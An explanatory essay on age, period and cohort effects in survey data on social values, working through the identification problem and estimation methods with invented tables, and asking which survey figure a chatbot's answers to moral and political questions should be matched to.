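# Age, period and cohort effects in value change, and which values an AI should match

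## What are age, period and cohort effects, and why do they matter for AI?

Age, period and cohort effects are three sources of difference and change in a population's views. In an age effect, people change their views as they grow older. In a period effect, events change everyone's views at about the same time. In a cohort effect, people born later hold different views from the people they replace. Sociologists and political scientists use the distinction to explain why a society's values change, and sometimes to guess how they will change next. Anyone who wants a chatbot's answers to moral and political questions to reflect a society's views has to say which point in time they mean, since the society's answers in 1990 and in 2020 will differ.

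An *age effect* is a difference in values that comes from growing older or from a stage of life. For example, many people take no interest in schools until they have a child in one. A *period effect* is a change that reaches people of all ages at about the same time. When prices jump, both students and pensioners start to name the cost of living as the country's main problem. A *cohort* is a group of people born in the same year or span of years, and a *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between cohorts. Someone who grew up with food rationing may at eighty still hate throwing bread away, while a grandchild does it without a thought and probably always will.

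Most real changes mix the three effects. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) uses vocabulary as an example. People learn words as they get older and may lose some in old age (age); radio, television and the internet have reduced everyone's reading (period); and people born later spent more years in education (cohort). Fosse and Winship treat age, survey year and birth year as stand-ins for causes that researchers have usually not measured, so finding a cohort effect doesn't explain what about growing up at that time made the difference.

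### Surveys and the age-by-year table

Nearly all the evidence comes from two kinds of survey. In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers put the same questions to a new sample in each wave. One example is the US General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey of American adults that has run since 1972, according to *About the GSS* by NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that conducts it. NORC ran the survey almost every year until 1994 and every second year after that. The World Values Survey does something similar across countries, with national samples and a common questionnaire. Its organisers say it has covered over 120 countries since 1981; EUI's *World Values Survey*, a data guide from the European University Institute, lists seven waves in over 90 countries and an eighth that began in January 2024.

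In a *panel*, researchers survey the same people in each wave. The forty-year-olds in a cross-section from 2000 were born in the same year as the twenty-year-olds in one from 1980, but they are different people. If the two groups have the same average, it may be that nobody changed, or that equal numbers changed in opposite directions. Only a panel can show which happened. But researchers who follow a single cohort for twenty years cannot separate the effect of getting older from the effect of living through those particular years.

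Researchers usually arrange repeated cross-sections in a table with ages down the side and survey years along the top, often called a Lexis table after the German economist Wilhelm Lexis. The table below shows the percentage of people in an imaginary country who think it is acceptable for a couple to live together without marrying. To keep the arithmetic easy, the country contains only people aged 20, 40 and 60, in equal numbers.

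| Age | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **40% (born 1960)** | 55% (born 1980) | 70% (born 2000) |
| 40 | 30% (born 1940) | **45% (born 1960)** | 60% (born 1980) |
| 60 | 20% (born 1920) | 35% (born 1940) | **50% (born 1960)** |
| All adults | 30% | 45% | 60% |

After twenty years everyone is twenty years older, so a cohort moves one column to the right and one row down. The diagonal in bold shows people born in 1960: 40 per cent of them accepted unmarried couples at age 20, 45 per cent at 40 and 50 per cent at 60. The cohorts born in 1920 and 2000 appear only once each. *Dissecting the Lexis Table* (Fosse, 2023) explains what each direction compares. A diagonal follows one cohort as it ages through calendar time, which gives within-cohort change, here a rise of 5 points every twenty years. A row compares successive cohorts at the same age, and here acceptance rises by 15 points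 from each cohort to the next. A column compares people of different ages in a single survey, and here acceptance falls by 10 points with each older group.

Each of the three comparisons mixes two effects, because no direction in the table changes only one of age, year and birth year. Moving along a diagonal changes age and year, moving along a row changes year and birth year, and moving down a column changes age and birth year.

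### How a society can change although nobody in it does

The idea that societies change as their members are replaced is much older than surveys. David Hume imagined human generations succeeding one another like butterflies, each gone before the next arrived, and argued that each generation could then choose its own form of government without regard to its ancestors. Auguste Comte supposed that longer lives would slow progress, because the old would hold it back for longer. The sociologist Karl Mannheim recounts both arguments in *The Problem of Generations* (1952), first published in German in 1927–28.

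In the part of his essay that is also available separately in English as *The Sociological Problem of Generations* (Mannheim, 2014), Mannheim imagined a generation that lived for ever and had no successors. Its members would have to learn to forget. Real societies don't need to, because people who carry the old experience die and newcomers meet the culture for the first time, which Mannheim called "fresh contact". Emigrants and peasants who move to the city also experience fresh contact, but he thought it could be much more radical when it comes with birth, because the new attitude arises in a different person who has nothing to unlearn.

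He expected the new attitude to last because, on his account, early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world" that gives later experiences their meaning. Even people who spend the rest of their lives rejecting that view stay tied to it, because it determines what they reject.

Fosse and Winship summarize Mannheim as saying that each cohort keeps its own values and beliefs until death. Mannheim's own essay allows for more change. He thought that pupils educate their teachers as well as the reverse, and that in times of rapid change the old become more receptive to the young, sometimes more adaptable than the generations in between. He also denied that a shared birth year makes a generation. Young people in Prussia and in China around 1800 had nothing relevant in common, and within Germany one youth group of the period grew more conservative while another, which had lived through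 the same events, grew more liberal. A cohort's average in a table like the one above can therefore stay the same while two groups within the cohort move apart.

The demographer Norman Ryder made this idea usable for survey researchers in a 1965 article. *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, reprinted as Ryder (1985), describes a "demographic metabolism" in which a society outlives its members because new birth cohorts keep entering it. These arrivals threaten the society's stability but also give it the chance to transform itself. Cohorts come to differ because schooling changes, young people shape one another, and each cohort lives through a different period of history.

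If nobody changes their mind after the age of 20, the 1980 column of the invented table is enough to work out acceptance in 2000. By then the people who were 60 in 1980 have died. Those born in 1960, now 40, are still at 40 per cent, and those born in 1940, now 60, are still at 30. If the new 20-year-olds stand 10 points above the last ones, as each cohort in the column stands above the one before it, they are at 50. The average of 50, 40 and 30 is 40, so acceptance in the country has risen from 30 to 40 per cent without any individual changing their opinion. Researchers call this mechanism *cohort replacement*.

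In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart starts from the idea that people attend most to whatever they lack. A man lost in the desert thinks about water, and once he has it he thinks about food. But people also tend to keep the priorities of the conditions in which they grew up. Inglehart's example is a miser who knew hardship as a child, saw thrift as the way out, and went on hoarding long after he had enough. If that is typical, Europeans who grew up with war and shortage should go on putting order and economic security first, while those who grew up in the prosperous decades after 1945 should care more about free speech and having a say. In a later restatement, *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), Inglehart calls these two ideas the *scarcity hypothesis* and the *socialisation hypothesis*. The socialisation hypothesis,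 which matters more here, is the assumption that basic values mostly form before adulthood, and that a society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

Duch and Taylor (1993) dispute this explanation. In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, they found that economic security while people were growing up had no significant impact on their later scores. The state of the economy at the time of the interview did affect scores, which is a period effect, and education explained why younger cohorts scored higher. Most people finish their schooling young, so a gap caused by schooling could last as long as one caused by a secure childhood. The disagreement is therefore about why cohorts differ, which matters for predicting the next cohort's values.

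### Why an age gap in one survey does not show the direction

An age gap in a single survey doesn't show whether a country's views are changing. In the 1980 column, acceptance of unmarried couples runs from 40 per cent among the young to 20 per cent among the old. The calculation above gave an average of 40 per cent in 2000 because it assumed that people keep their views. Suppose instead that people become less accepting as they age, so that each generation starts adult life at 40 per cent and drops to 30 by middle age and 20 by sixty, as their parents did. The 2000 survey would then look exactly like the 1980 one. The average would stay at 30 per cent indefinitely, and every survey would show the same age gap.

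Inglehart's first data came from six West European countries in 1970. Among people over 65, those who put economic and physical security first outnumbered those who put self-expression first by about twelve to one. Among people under 25, the two groups were close to even. He saw that society as a whole would not change if the young became like their grandparents by 65, but would change profoundly if they stayed as they were. He wrote in 2008 that with one survey "one cannot be sure" which would happen.

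His 1971 article explains that whether a single survey allows a forecast depends on how sure one is that the thing measured stays the same as people age. In the same 1970 survey, 87 per cent of Dutch people aged 16 to 24 had gone beyond primary school, against 25 per cent of those aged 65 and over. People don't lose their schooling as they age, so one can safely predict that the Dutch population will become better educated. There is no such guarantee for values, and researchers dispute whether they are as stable as schooling.

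If a recession makes everybody more anxious about money, a young cohort will move towards the views of its elders for a few years, and a researcher who looks at too few years may mistake this for an effect of ageing. In the invented table, the later columns match neither forecast from 1980. The average for 2000 is 45 per cent, because the new 20-year-olds started at 55 and each older cohort rose by 5 points. Even with all three columns, we can't tell whether those 5 points came from ageing or from the period, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year.

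The same uncertainty applies to many current claims about generations. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* opens with the finding that the two youngest adult generations in the United States, Gen Z and the Millennials, are more likely than their elders to want the government to do more. Pew's researchers say a single survey can't show whether these generations will still want that at sixty, and they ask for data over many years, ideally at least fifty. They used nearly sixty years of census survey data to re-examine two generation gaps that had looked much alike when the Center first reported them. Their statistical model relies on assumptions that, they admit, may not always hold. The lower marriage rate of Millennials still looked like a difference between generations, but other factors in the model better explained their lower rate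 of moving house.

### Value targets for AI systems

A *value target* is the set of human answers that an AI system is built or tested to match. For a chatbot, the target might be a national sample's answers to a few hundred survey questions. A tester would ask the chatbot the same questions and measure how far its answers are from the sample's. For a single yes-or-no question, the target is one percentage, and the age-by-year table shows that there is more than one to choose from.

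The *current-average target* is the average across all adults in the latest survey, which is 60 per cent in the invented country in 2020. Even the latest data are always somewhat old. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) announced the release of the 2024 General Social Survey data in June 2025, and a system may stay in use for years after its developers have chosen their data. A chatbot matched to the 2000 average and never updated would be 15 points behind the country by 2020.

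The *young-cohort target* uses only the values of the youngest adults, or gives them extra weight. Based on the 20-year-olds alone, it is 70 per cent. The *projected target* is a forecast of the society's later values. There is no survey data for 2040, so the figure depends on the forecasting method. If each row rises by another 15 points, the 2040 average is 75 per cent. If people grow out of their early views and nothing else changes, it is 60 per cent, the same as in 2020.

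A developer could prefer the young-cohort target for reasons other than forecasting, such as that the young will live with the technology longest. But a developer who prefers it because he or she thinks the young show where society is heading is assuming that young people will keep their views, and the 2020 survey alone is not enough to support that assumption. In the invented country, it raises the target from 60 to 70 per cent.

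## Why can survey data alone not separate the three effects?

More surveys cannot settle whether young people will keep their views, because a person's age and the year of the survey together determine the birth year. Researchers call this the *identification problem*. It means that no amount of data yields estimates of all three *linear effects*, the parts of the age, period and cohort effects that rise or fall at a steady rate. The psychologist Julia Rohrer, writing in the LIFE Newsletter (2025) of a research school on the human life course, traces the debate to the 1870s, when researchers first worked out the equations.

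### The additive model

Researchers usually start from the *additive model*, in which the three effects simply add up:

average answer = baseline + age effect + period effect + cohort effect

In its full form, every age group, survey year and birth cohort has a number of its own, so an effect can curve or jump. The trouble lies in the straight-line part, which needs only one number, a slope, for each effect:

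Y = m + a·A + p·P + c·C

Y is the percentage of people who agree with some statement, and m is the baseline. A, P and C are age, survey year (period) and birth year (cohort), counted in decades from a chosen starting point. The slopes a, p and c are the percentage points by which Y changes with each decade of age, survey year and birth year.

Now take any number v, add it to the age slope and the cohort slope, and subtract it from the period slope:

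Y = m + (a + v)·A + (p − v)·P + (c + v)·C

The new prediction differs from the old one by v·(A + C − P). Age (A) plus birth year (C) equals survey year (P), so the two predictions are the same for every person in every survey, whatever the value of v.

Researchers normally isolate one cause by holding the others constant. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, remarks that doing this for age, period and cohort would require either a technology that ages people without time passing or a time machine. He concludes only that the three effects are much harder to find, not that they are unreal.

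### Three accounts of one table

Suppose pollsters in another imaginary country ask people every ten years whether divorce is acceptable. The country has equal numbers of people aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The invented figures are the percentages who agree.

| Age | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 46 | 52 |
| 40 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
| 50 | 32 | 38 | 44 |
| 60 | 28 | 34 | 40 |
| 70 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
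| All adults | 32 | 38 | 44 |

Agreement drops by 4 points with each step down a column and rises by 6 with each step along a row. It rises by 2 with each step along a diagonal. Among people born in 1970, for example, agreement is 40 per cent at age 30, 42 per cent at 40 and 44 per cent at 50.

At least three quite different accounts fit this table exactly, each leaving out one of the three effects. The figures are in points per decade.

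| Account | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| No cohort effect | −4 | +6 | 0 |
| No period effect | +2 | 0 | +6 |

The 60-year-olds of 2020 stand at 40 per cent, the same as the 30-year-olds of 2000. The 2020 group is three decades older, was surveyed two decades later and was born one decade earlier. If there is no age effect, the later survey date adds 4 points and the earlier birth subtracts 4. If there is no cohort effect, ageing subtracts 12 and the later survey date adds 12. If there is no period effect, ageing adds 6 and the earlier birth subtracts 6. The result is 40 each time, and the other fourteen cells work out in the same way.

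The three accounts describe different societies. With no age effect, growing older doesn't change people's opinions, the times make everyone slightly more accepting of divorce, and each cohort stays 4 points above the one born ten years earlier. With no cohort effect, all cohorts are alike. People become less accepting as they age, but the times make everyone more accepting by a larger amount. With no period effect, people become more accepting as they age, and each cohort is more accepting than the last for reasons that go back to its youth.

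In 2020 the 30-year-olds are 16 points ahead of the 70-year-olds. If there is no age effect, the whole gap is a lasting difference between generations. If there is no cohort effect, the whole gap comes from age, and the young will lose their lead as they get older. If there is no period effect, the lasting difference between the generations is 24 points, and ageing has raised the older group by 8. The table can't show which of these explanations is true. All three also give the same predictions for 2030 if all the trends continue.

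Several effects together can also produce the same data as a single effect. In Bell's example, if health improves by one point with each year of age, each calendar year and each later birth year, the data are the same as if only the calendar year mattered and health improved by two points with each one.

### What the data do determine

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if enough data of the right kind would determine it. None of the three slopes is identified, but the sum of the age and period slopes is, and so is the sum of the period and cohort slopes. In each sum, the v added to one slope cancels the v subtracted from the period slope. On all three accounts of the invented country, age plus period (the change along a diagonal) is 2, and period plus cohort (the change along a row) is 6.

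Rohrer describes the result geometrically, in a space with one axis for each slope. Each point in this space is a combination of age, period and cohort slopes. The points where the age and period slopes add up to 2 form a plane, and the points where the period and cohort slopes add up to 6 form another. The two planes cross in a line, which researchers call the *solution line*. Every point on it fits the data equally well. Fixing one slope determines the other two, so if agreement rises by 1 point per decade of age, the period slope must be 1 and the cohort slope 5.

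The line still rules out some explanations. The cohort slope in the invented country is always 4 points above the age slope, so people there cannot be becoming more accepting with age while later generations become less so. Ageing and the times cannot both be reducing agreement either, since the two slopes add up to a rise. Three slopes can be positive or negative in eight combinations, and in their 2019 review Fosse and Winship show that the data alone always rule out at least four. Four remain for this table. Narrowing them further requires assumptions from outside the data, and different methods for estimating the effects rest on different assumptions.

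Ryder thought it was a waste of time to try to separate age, period and cohort effects. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) quotes him calling their separate contributions "a question without an answer". Fosse and Winship show how much a researcher can describe with the two sums alone. They used the answers of 63,128 people in the US General Social Survey to score how strongly Americans identified with a political party, from 0 for independents to 3 for strong partisans. Attachment rose markedly within cohorts as they got older, and it was lower in each later cohort at the same age. Both findings hold without any assumption about the separate effects, but they don't show whether Americans grew more partisan because they aged or because of the decades they lived through.

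Survey data can also identify departures from straight lines, as long as the three effects add together. Suppose a popular television series about a divorced couple raises agreement by 5 points at every age in 2010, and the increase is gone by 2020. The 2010 column would be 51, 47, 43, 39 and 35. An age effect would appear at the same age in every survey, and a cohort effect would follow people along the diagonal into 2020, so only a period effect fits. Any researcher will find that 2010 is 5 points above a straight line from 2000 to 2020.

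The data identify only how far each effect departs from a straight line, not the slope of that line. They therefore cannot show whether the times turned against divorce after 2010. If there is no cohort effect, the period effect relative to 2000 is 11 points in 2010 and 12 in 2020, so the times became slightly more favourable. If the period effect has no slope, it is 5 points in 2010 and 0 in 2020, so they became less favourable. The same problem affects curves over the life course. A U-shaped departure from the age trend may mean that people decline and then recover, or that a steep rise speeds up slightly with age. In an earlier study, Bell assumed that mental health in Britain had no period trend. Under that assumption, what had looked like a worsening until midlife followed by recovery became a more continuous decline.

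The width of the age groups also has to match the interval between surveys. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) reviews a problem that arises when the age groups are wider, for instance when researchers use ten-year age groups but run a survey every year. Each cohort then differs from the survey year by a multiple of ten, so adding any pattern that repeats every ten years to the period effects and subtracting it from the cohort effects leaves every prediction unchanged. The statistician Theodore Holford warned in 2006 that researchers could mistake such a pattern for a real cycle. The invented table avoids this problem because its ages and surveys are both ten years apart.

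### Why larger samples and longer panels do not help

A single survey contains only one column of the table, so each older age group was also born earlier. The 4-point drop from one age group to the next is therefore the age slope minus the cohort slope. According to Fosse, Ryder complained that this kind of comparison "fosters the illusion of immutable structure".

A panel that follows one cohort cannot separate age effects from period effects. Researchers who interviewed the 30-year-olds of 2000 again in 2010 and 2020 would record 40, 42 and 44 per cent. That rise of 2 points per decade is the sum of the age slope and the period slope.

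Combining several panels, such as the British studies that follow people born in 1946, 1970 and 2000, gives variation in age, survey year and birth year. Age still equals survey year minus birth year for every person in every wave, so the three remain linked. Longer panels and larger samples narrow the margin of error around each cell, but three accounts fit the invented table even though it has no margin of error.

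Rohrer simulated an outcome whose causes she had chosen, to show how good data can mislead. The outcome rose by 0.4 points with each year of age, fell by 0.3 with each calendar year and rose by 0.5 with each later birth year. Lines connecting the points for each cohort rose by 0.1 per year of age, while lines connecting the points for each survey year fell by 0.1. Neither slope is close to the true age effect of 0.4. Her article *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* explains that the problem would remain even if researchers observed the entire population.

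### When events strike the young harder than the old

All of this assumes that the three effects add together. Schulhofer-Wohl and Yang (2011), in *Modeling the Evolution of Age and Cohort Effects in Social Research*, explain that this requires age to have the same influence in every period, current conditions to affect people of all ages equally, and the differences between cohorts never to change. They argue that real processes often violate these conditions. The influenza epidemic of 1918 killed especially many people in their teens and twenties, so the effect of that year depended on a person's age.

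The same can happen with habits and opinions. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model*, suggest churchgoing as a likely example, since older people's habits are probably harder to change while attendance among the young may be falling. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable, here the period, depends on the value of another, here age.

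Suppose a much-discussed court case shortly before 2010 raises agreement among the invented country's 30-year-olds by 10 points, so that their 2010 figure is 56 instead of 46, and changes no one else's views. If the change lasts, the same people are at 58 instead of 48 in 2020, and the additive model gives people born in 1980 a cohort effect of 10 points. If it fades, they are back at 48 in 2020, only their 2010 figure is out of line, and no combination of age, period and cohort effects fits the table exactly. In both cases the cause is an event that moved one age group. A cohort effect of this kind is the lasting result of such an event, not a third cause alongside age and period.

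Luo and Hodges define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, and they think Ryder meant the same thing. They base this on his statement that cohorts come to differ when social change "has variant import for persons of unlike age" and its consequences persist. Under their definition, a change that affects all ages alike leaves no cohort effect. They think the identification problem stems from a conceptual mistake, the belief that there is a separate cohort effect to estimate.

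Luo and Hodges's definition of a cohort effect removes the problem, but it can miss a steady difference between generations. Every age group in the invented table gains 6 points per decade, so by their definition the country has no cohort effects. That leaves an age slope of −4 and a period slope of 6, as in the no-cohort account. The definition also finds no cohort effect in the country where cohort replacement alone raised acceptance of unmarried couples from 30 to 40 per cent, because there too every age group gained the same number of points. Luo and Hodges admit that their model appears to favour age and period. They defend this choice by arguing that researchers usually want a general age pattern and that period effects stand for changes to which everyone is exposed. Those are reasons to describe the data this way, but they can't show that a steady difference between generations is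 absent.

Schulhofer-Wohl and Yang keep more of the older idea. In their model, an event's initial effect depends on a person's age, and that effect then lasts, grows or fades over time. The fixed cohort effect of the additive model is the extreme case in which only conditions at birth count and their influence never fades. A pure period effect is the opposite extreme, in which an event affects all ages equally and its influence is gone by the following year. Whether cohort effects exist therefore depends on how long impressions last. When they applied the model to about 150 years of Swedish death rates, it fitted far better than the additive one, and the influence of early-life conditions lasted several years but probably not into old age. Opinions may last longer than the effects of a childhood illness.

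Except in special cases, the data determine the quantities in Schulhofer-Wohl and Yang's richer model. This is compatible with Fosse and Winship's 2019 review, which points out that each interaction added to the additive model makes the identification problem worse. The review is about interactions added to three separate effects, whereas Schulhofer-Wohl and Yang build the cohort effect out of the interactions. However, their model doesn't help with a table as regular as the invented one. All three accounts of that table are additive, and the richer model allows all of them because it includes the additive model as a special case.

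Interactions also weaken the claim that survey data can identify departures from straight lines, which is true only if the effects are additive. Comparisons along rows and diagonals remain valid because they are differences between percentages, but one figure for each kind of comparison is no longer enough. If the court case made a lasting impression, people born in 1980 gained 2 points between the ages of 30 and 40, the same as the cohorts before them. But agreement among 30-year-olds rose by 16 points between 2000 and 2010 and then fell by 4 by 2020, while agreement among 40-year-olds rose by 6 points in the first decade and 16 in the second.

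## How do researchers estimate the effects anyway, and what does each method assume?

Anyone who reports a single age slope, period slope and cohort slope has picked one point on the solution line. That choice requires an assumption, and the methods differ mainly in how easy the assumption is to see. For the country in the divorce example, the same fifteen percentages give a cohort slope anywhere from 0 to 6, depending on the method.

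### Leaving out one of the three

According to Fosse and Winship, by far the most common method is to leave out one of the three variables, sometimes without saying so. A researcher who compares cohorts of different ages and ignores the survey year has assumed that period had no effect, either as a steady trend or in any single year. Each of the three accounts of the invented country leaves out a different variable, so the cohort slope was 4, 0 or 6.

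Researchers can check part of this assumption. For example, if agreement jumped at every age in 2010, a model without the survey year will fit noticeably worse. Fosse and Winship advise anyone who wants to drop a variable to run this test first. But a variable can pass the test and still have a slope. The invented table has no curves or jumps, so all three variables pass, and the three cohort slopes remain just as far apart.

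Leaving out the survey year adds the period slope to both the age slope and the cohort slope. Roemer, Bonner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond age and generations*, examined how much such omissions matter in personality research, using four large sets of repeated cross-sections from 2003 to 2022 with more than two million people in total. They found that setting one of the three effects to zero could greatly change the conclusions, more so for differences between generations than between ages.

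### Setting two groups equal

In the 1970s and 1980s, most researchers used an assumption that looks much smaller. They estimated a separate effect for each age group, survey year and cohort, but required two of those effects, usually adjacent ones, to be equal. One such constraint is enough to produce a unique answer. In a study of tuberculosis deaths, for example, Mason and Smith assumed that age had the same effect on children aged 5–9 as on those aged 10–14. Fosse and Winship say many of these constraints were arbitrary, but they consider Mason and Smith's a notable exception because it had a theoretical basis.

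Someone who thinks the times had much the same effect in two of the three survey years could set the effects of any two years equal. The choice of pair matters a lot in the example where a television series raised agreement by 5 points in 2010 alone. The table gives the resulting slopes in points per decade.

| Survey years set equal | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2010 | +7 | −5 | +11 |
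| 2000 and 2020 | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| 2010 and 2020 | −3 | +5 | +1 |

All three versions reproduce every cell of the table exactly, so the fit cannot reveal a wrong assumption. The first and third differ so much because making 2010 equal to 2000 requires the period slope to cancel the 5-point bump. That slope moves opinion against divorce by 5 points per decade, and the age and cohort slopes must rise to compensate.

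A small error in an assumption can cause a much larger error in the estimates. Suppose that ageing from 30 to 40 raises agreement by 1 point, and a researcher who considers this negligible sets the two ages equal. In the regular table, the researcher then gets a cohort slope of 4 instead of 5. Because the oldest and youngest cohorts were born 60 years apart, the estimated gap between them is off by 6 points. Willard Rodgers, an early critic whom Fosse and Winship quote, called such constraints "exquisitely precise".

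Some researchers make a similar assumption without stating it. They use age groups and cohorts of different widths, so that age and period no longer exactly determine cohort and the software can produce an estimate. Bell and Jones (2014), in *Another 'futile quest'?*, object that grouping the data only hides the problem. The estimate is right only if the effects really change in steps at the group boundaries, and researchers rarely know where those steps are.

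### The shortest solution

The *intrinsic estimator* does not require the researcher to choose which groups to set equal. Yang Yang, Kenneth Land, Wenjiang Fu and co-authors developed it in a series of articles in the 2000s. It selects the solution on the line with the smallest sum of squares, counting the baseline and all the estimated effects. This is the point on the line closest to the origin, where the baseline and all the effects are zero.

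The result depends on what the researcher measures the effects from, which statisticians call the *coding*. One can express each age effect as a difference from the average of all ages, from the youngest group or from the oldest. In ordinary models the choice is harmless, just as a mountain is equally far above its neighbour whether one measures both from sea level or from the valley floor. Here it changes which solution is the shortest. Applied to the regular table, the intrinsic estimator gives these slopes:

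| Effects measured from | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average of each kind | −2.8 | +4.8 | +1.2 |
| the first groups (age 30, year 2000, born 1930) | −1.8 | +3.8 | +2.2 |
| the last groups (age 70, year 2020, born 1990) | −4.0 | +6.0 | 0.0 |

Each cohort is about 2 points more accepting than the one born ten years earlier if the first groups are the reference point, but there are practically no lasting differences between generations if the last groups are.

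Luo, Hodges and colleagues (2014), in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, found the same problem in real data when they reanalysed three published studies with all three codings. In the death rates of American women from 1960 to 1999, the period trend rose when they measured from the average and fell when they measured from the first groups. In a ten-word vocabulary test from the General Social Survey, later cohorts appeared to know fewer words with one coding, more with another and about the same number with the third. The estimates for Americans' trust in other people varied less with the coding. The age and period trends kept their general direction, but a rise in trust among cohorts born between 1892 and 1942 disappeared when the researchers measured from the first groups.

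They also prove that for any point on the solution line, some coding makes that point the shortest solution. A researcher could therefore choose a conclusion first and then find a coding that produces it.

Luo and colleagues summarise the strong claims that the estimator's supporters made for it. Yang and her co-authors argued in 2008 that it comes close to the true trends, that it did better in simulated data than the older method of setting groups equal, and that it removes the influence of the coding. They accepted the sociologist Norval Glenn's standard that a method should give correct estimates more often than not, and concluded that theirs met it.

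Fosse and Winship, who criticize the method, grant that it gives a unique answer and that this answer varies less from sample to sample than any other estimate with the same coding. They also grant that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the value it would have in the whole population. Luo and colleagues reply that it is an unbiased estimate of the shortest solution, which need not be the set of effects that produced the data. They add that the older method has one clear advantage, because its results do not change with the coding.

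The two critiques share an author, Winship, so they are not independent, but a separate simulation also counts against the intrinsic estimator. In *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, Matsumoto (2023) generated 13 artificial data sets with known slopes and analysed them with ridge regression, which gives results similar to the intrinsic estimator. The estimates were close to the true slopes in four of the 13. In every case where the method failed, the data contained a real cohort trend, and the estimate of that trend was too close to zero.

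### Treating survey years and cohorts like schools

Education researchers often use *multilevel models*, which treat pupils as members of schools and estimate how far each school departs from the average. In 2006, Yang and Land proposed treating people similarly, as members of a survey year and a birth cohort. Their model fits a curve for age and a separate deviation for each survey year and each cohort. It assumes that these deviations are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and it pulls the estimates towards zero.

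According to Bell and Jones, Yang and Land accept that this arrangement does not solve the identification problem by itself. Yang and Land argue that researchers can solve it by also either adding a squared term for age or grouping birth cohorts into blocks of, say, five years.

The pull towards zero flattens the cohort trend. The invented table has only three survey years but seven cohorts. If cohorts differ by 4 points per decade, their deviations run from −12 to +12, and the squares add up to 448. The survey years add 8, for a total of 456. With no cohort trend, the survey years need deviations of −6, 0 and +6, whose squares add up to only 72. Software that penalises both kinds of deviation equally will therefore explain nearly everything by the period and the age curve. In practice it estimates a separate penalty for each, but Fosse and Winship found that published results from this model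 consistently show a flat cohort trend. The model rules out the steady change between generations that Mannheim and Ryder wrote about, although nobody chose that assumption.

Bell and Jones tested the model on artificial data. For each of seven scenarios they created 1,000 data sets of 20,000 people, aged 20 to 60 and surveyed between 1990 and 2010. They started the software at the true values so that a bad initial guess could not explain a failure.

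The model worked when periods and cohorts varied at random without any trend. When the researchers added a steady cohort trend, its estimates showed no age or cohort trend, but did show a period trend that did not exist. Grouping the cohorts into five-year blocks left the average error the same, but the model assigned the trend to different effects in different runs. The blocks helped only when the simulated opinions changed in those same five-year steps, and even then the age slope was about 9 per cent off. The errors returned when opinions changed in other steps. Adding a straight cohort trend to the model as a separate term gave the right answer only when there was no period trend.

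Bell and Jones suspect that real studies have the same fault. They cite an analysis of electoral volatility in the Netherlands from 1971 to 2010 that found a strong period trend and much weaker cohort effects. This surprised its author, because earlier research in Western Europe had found that generations mattered. A mixture of age and cohort trends could have produced the same data. The Dutch finding may still be right, but the model gives no way to tell which explanation is correct.

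Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, explain the failure mathematically. They prove that if a researcher treats only one of the three effects as random, the estimated trend of that effect is exactly zero, whatever the data. If two are random, as in Yang and Land's model, the result depends on how the trends curve. Luo and Hodges simulated data in which only cohort effects existed. When the cohort trend was a straight line, the software attributed it to age and period in all 100 data sets. When they added a strong enough curve to the trend, the software correctly attributed it to cohort in all 100. With a moderate curve, the results were erratic.

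They also compared versions of the model on the political views of 46,591 Americans, who placed themselves between 1974 and 2014 on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. In the version with random age effects, the country became substantially more conservative over those decades, later cohorts were more liberal, and age made little difference. In the version with random period and cohort effects, people became more conservative as they aged, and the baby boomers were more liberal than the cohorts before and after them. The two versions have opposite implications for whether a liberal young cohort will stay liberal.

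Bell and Jones still call the model's structure a conceptual advance. They think it is useful for studying one-off deviations, such as the unusually high American turnout in the 1960 election, provided that the researcher deals with trends separately and states that this requires assuming no period trend. They also think Yang's 2008 findings on happiness are probably sound, because the periods and cohorts in that study showed hardly any trend.

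Matsumoto also tried a *random walk* model, which penalises jumps between neighbouring groups rather than distance from zero. It penalises steady trends less, and it came close to the true slopes in 10 of the 13 cases. But Matsumoto had built the data so that every effect with a trend also zigzagged from one group to the next, and the model relied on those zigzags to identify which effects had trends. The method therefore assumes that an effect with irregularities is also the one with the trend. It still failed in three of the four cases where all three effects had trends.

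### Measuring the causes

A researcher who knows why cohorts or periods differ can use a measure of the cause in place of birth year or survey year. In 1977, George Farkas studied women's employment by age and cohort and used the unemployment rate instead of the survey year. Unemployment goes up and down, so it does not line up perfectly with age and birth year, and all the effects can be estimated. This *proxy* method assumes that the survey year affects women's employment only through unemployment. It also fails if the proxy changes by the same amount every year, because the proxy then lines up with age and birth year just as the survey year does.

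Winship and Harding (2008) loosened these requirements. They showed that it is enough to measure all the causes, of which there can be several, through which one of the three variables works. Fosse and Winship describe Winship and Harding's study of political alienation among Americans, which included cohort size, churchgoing, education, job status, the unemployment rate, the Watergate scandal and whether a Republican was president. Winship and Harding concluded that period effects dominated. Their model could have been inconsistent with the data in many ways, but it fitted well.

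Suppose that in the invented country each cohort has 8 percentage points more university graduates than the one born ten years earlier, and that a degree makes a person 50 points more likely to find divorce acceptable. If education is the only reason cohorts differ, the cohort slope is half of 8, or 4 points per decade, which makes the age slope 0 and the period slope 2. But if later cohorts also had less religious childhoods, and this adds 1 point per decade, the true cohort slope is 5, and the age and period slopes are both 1.

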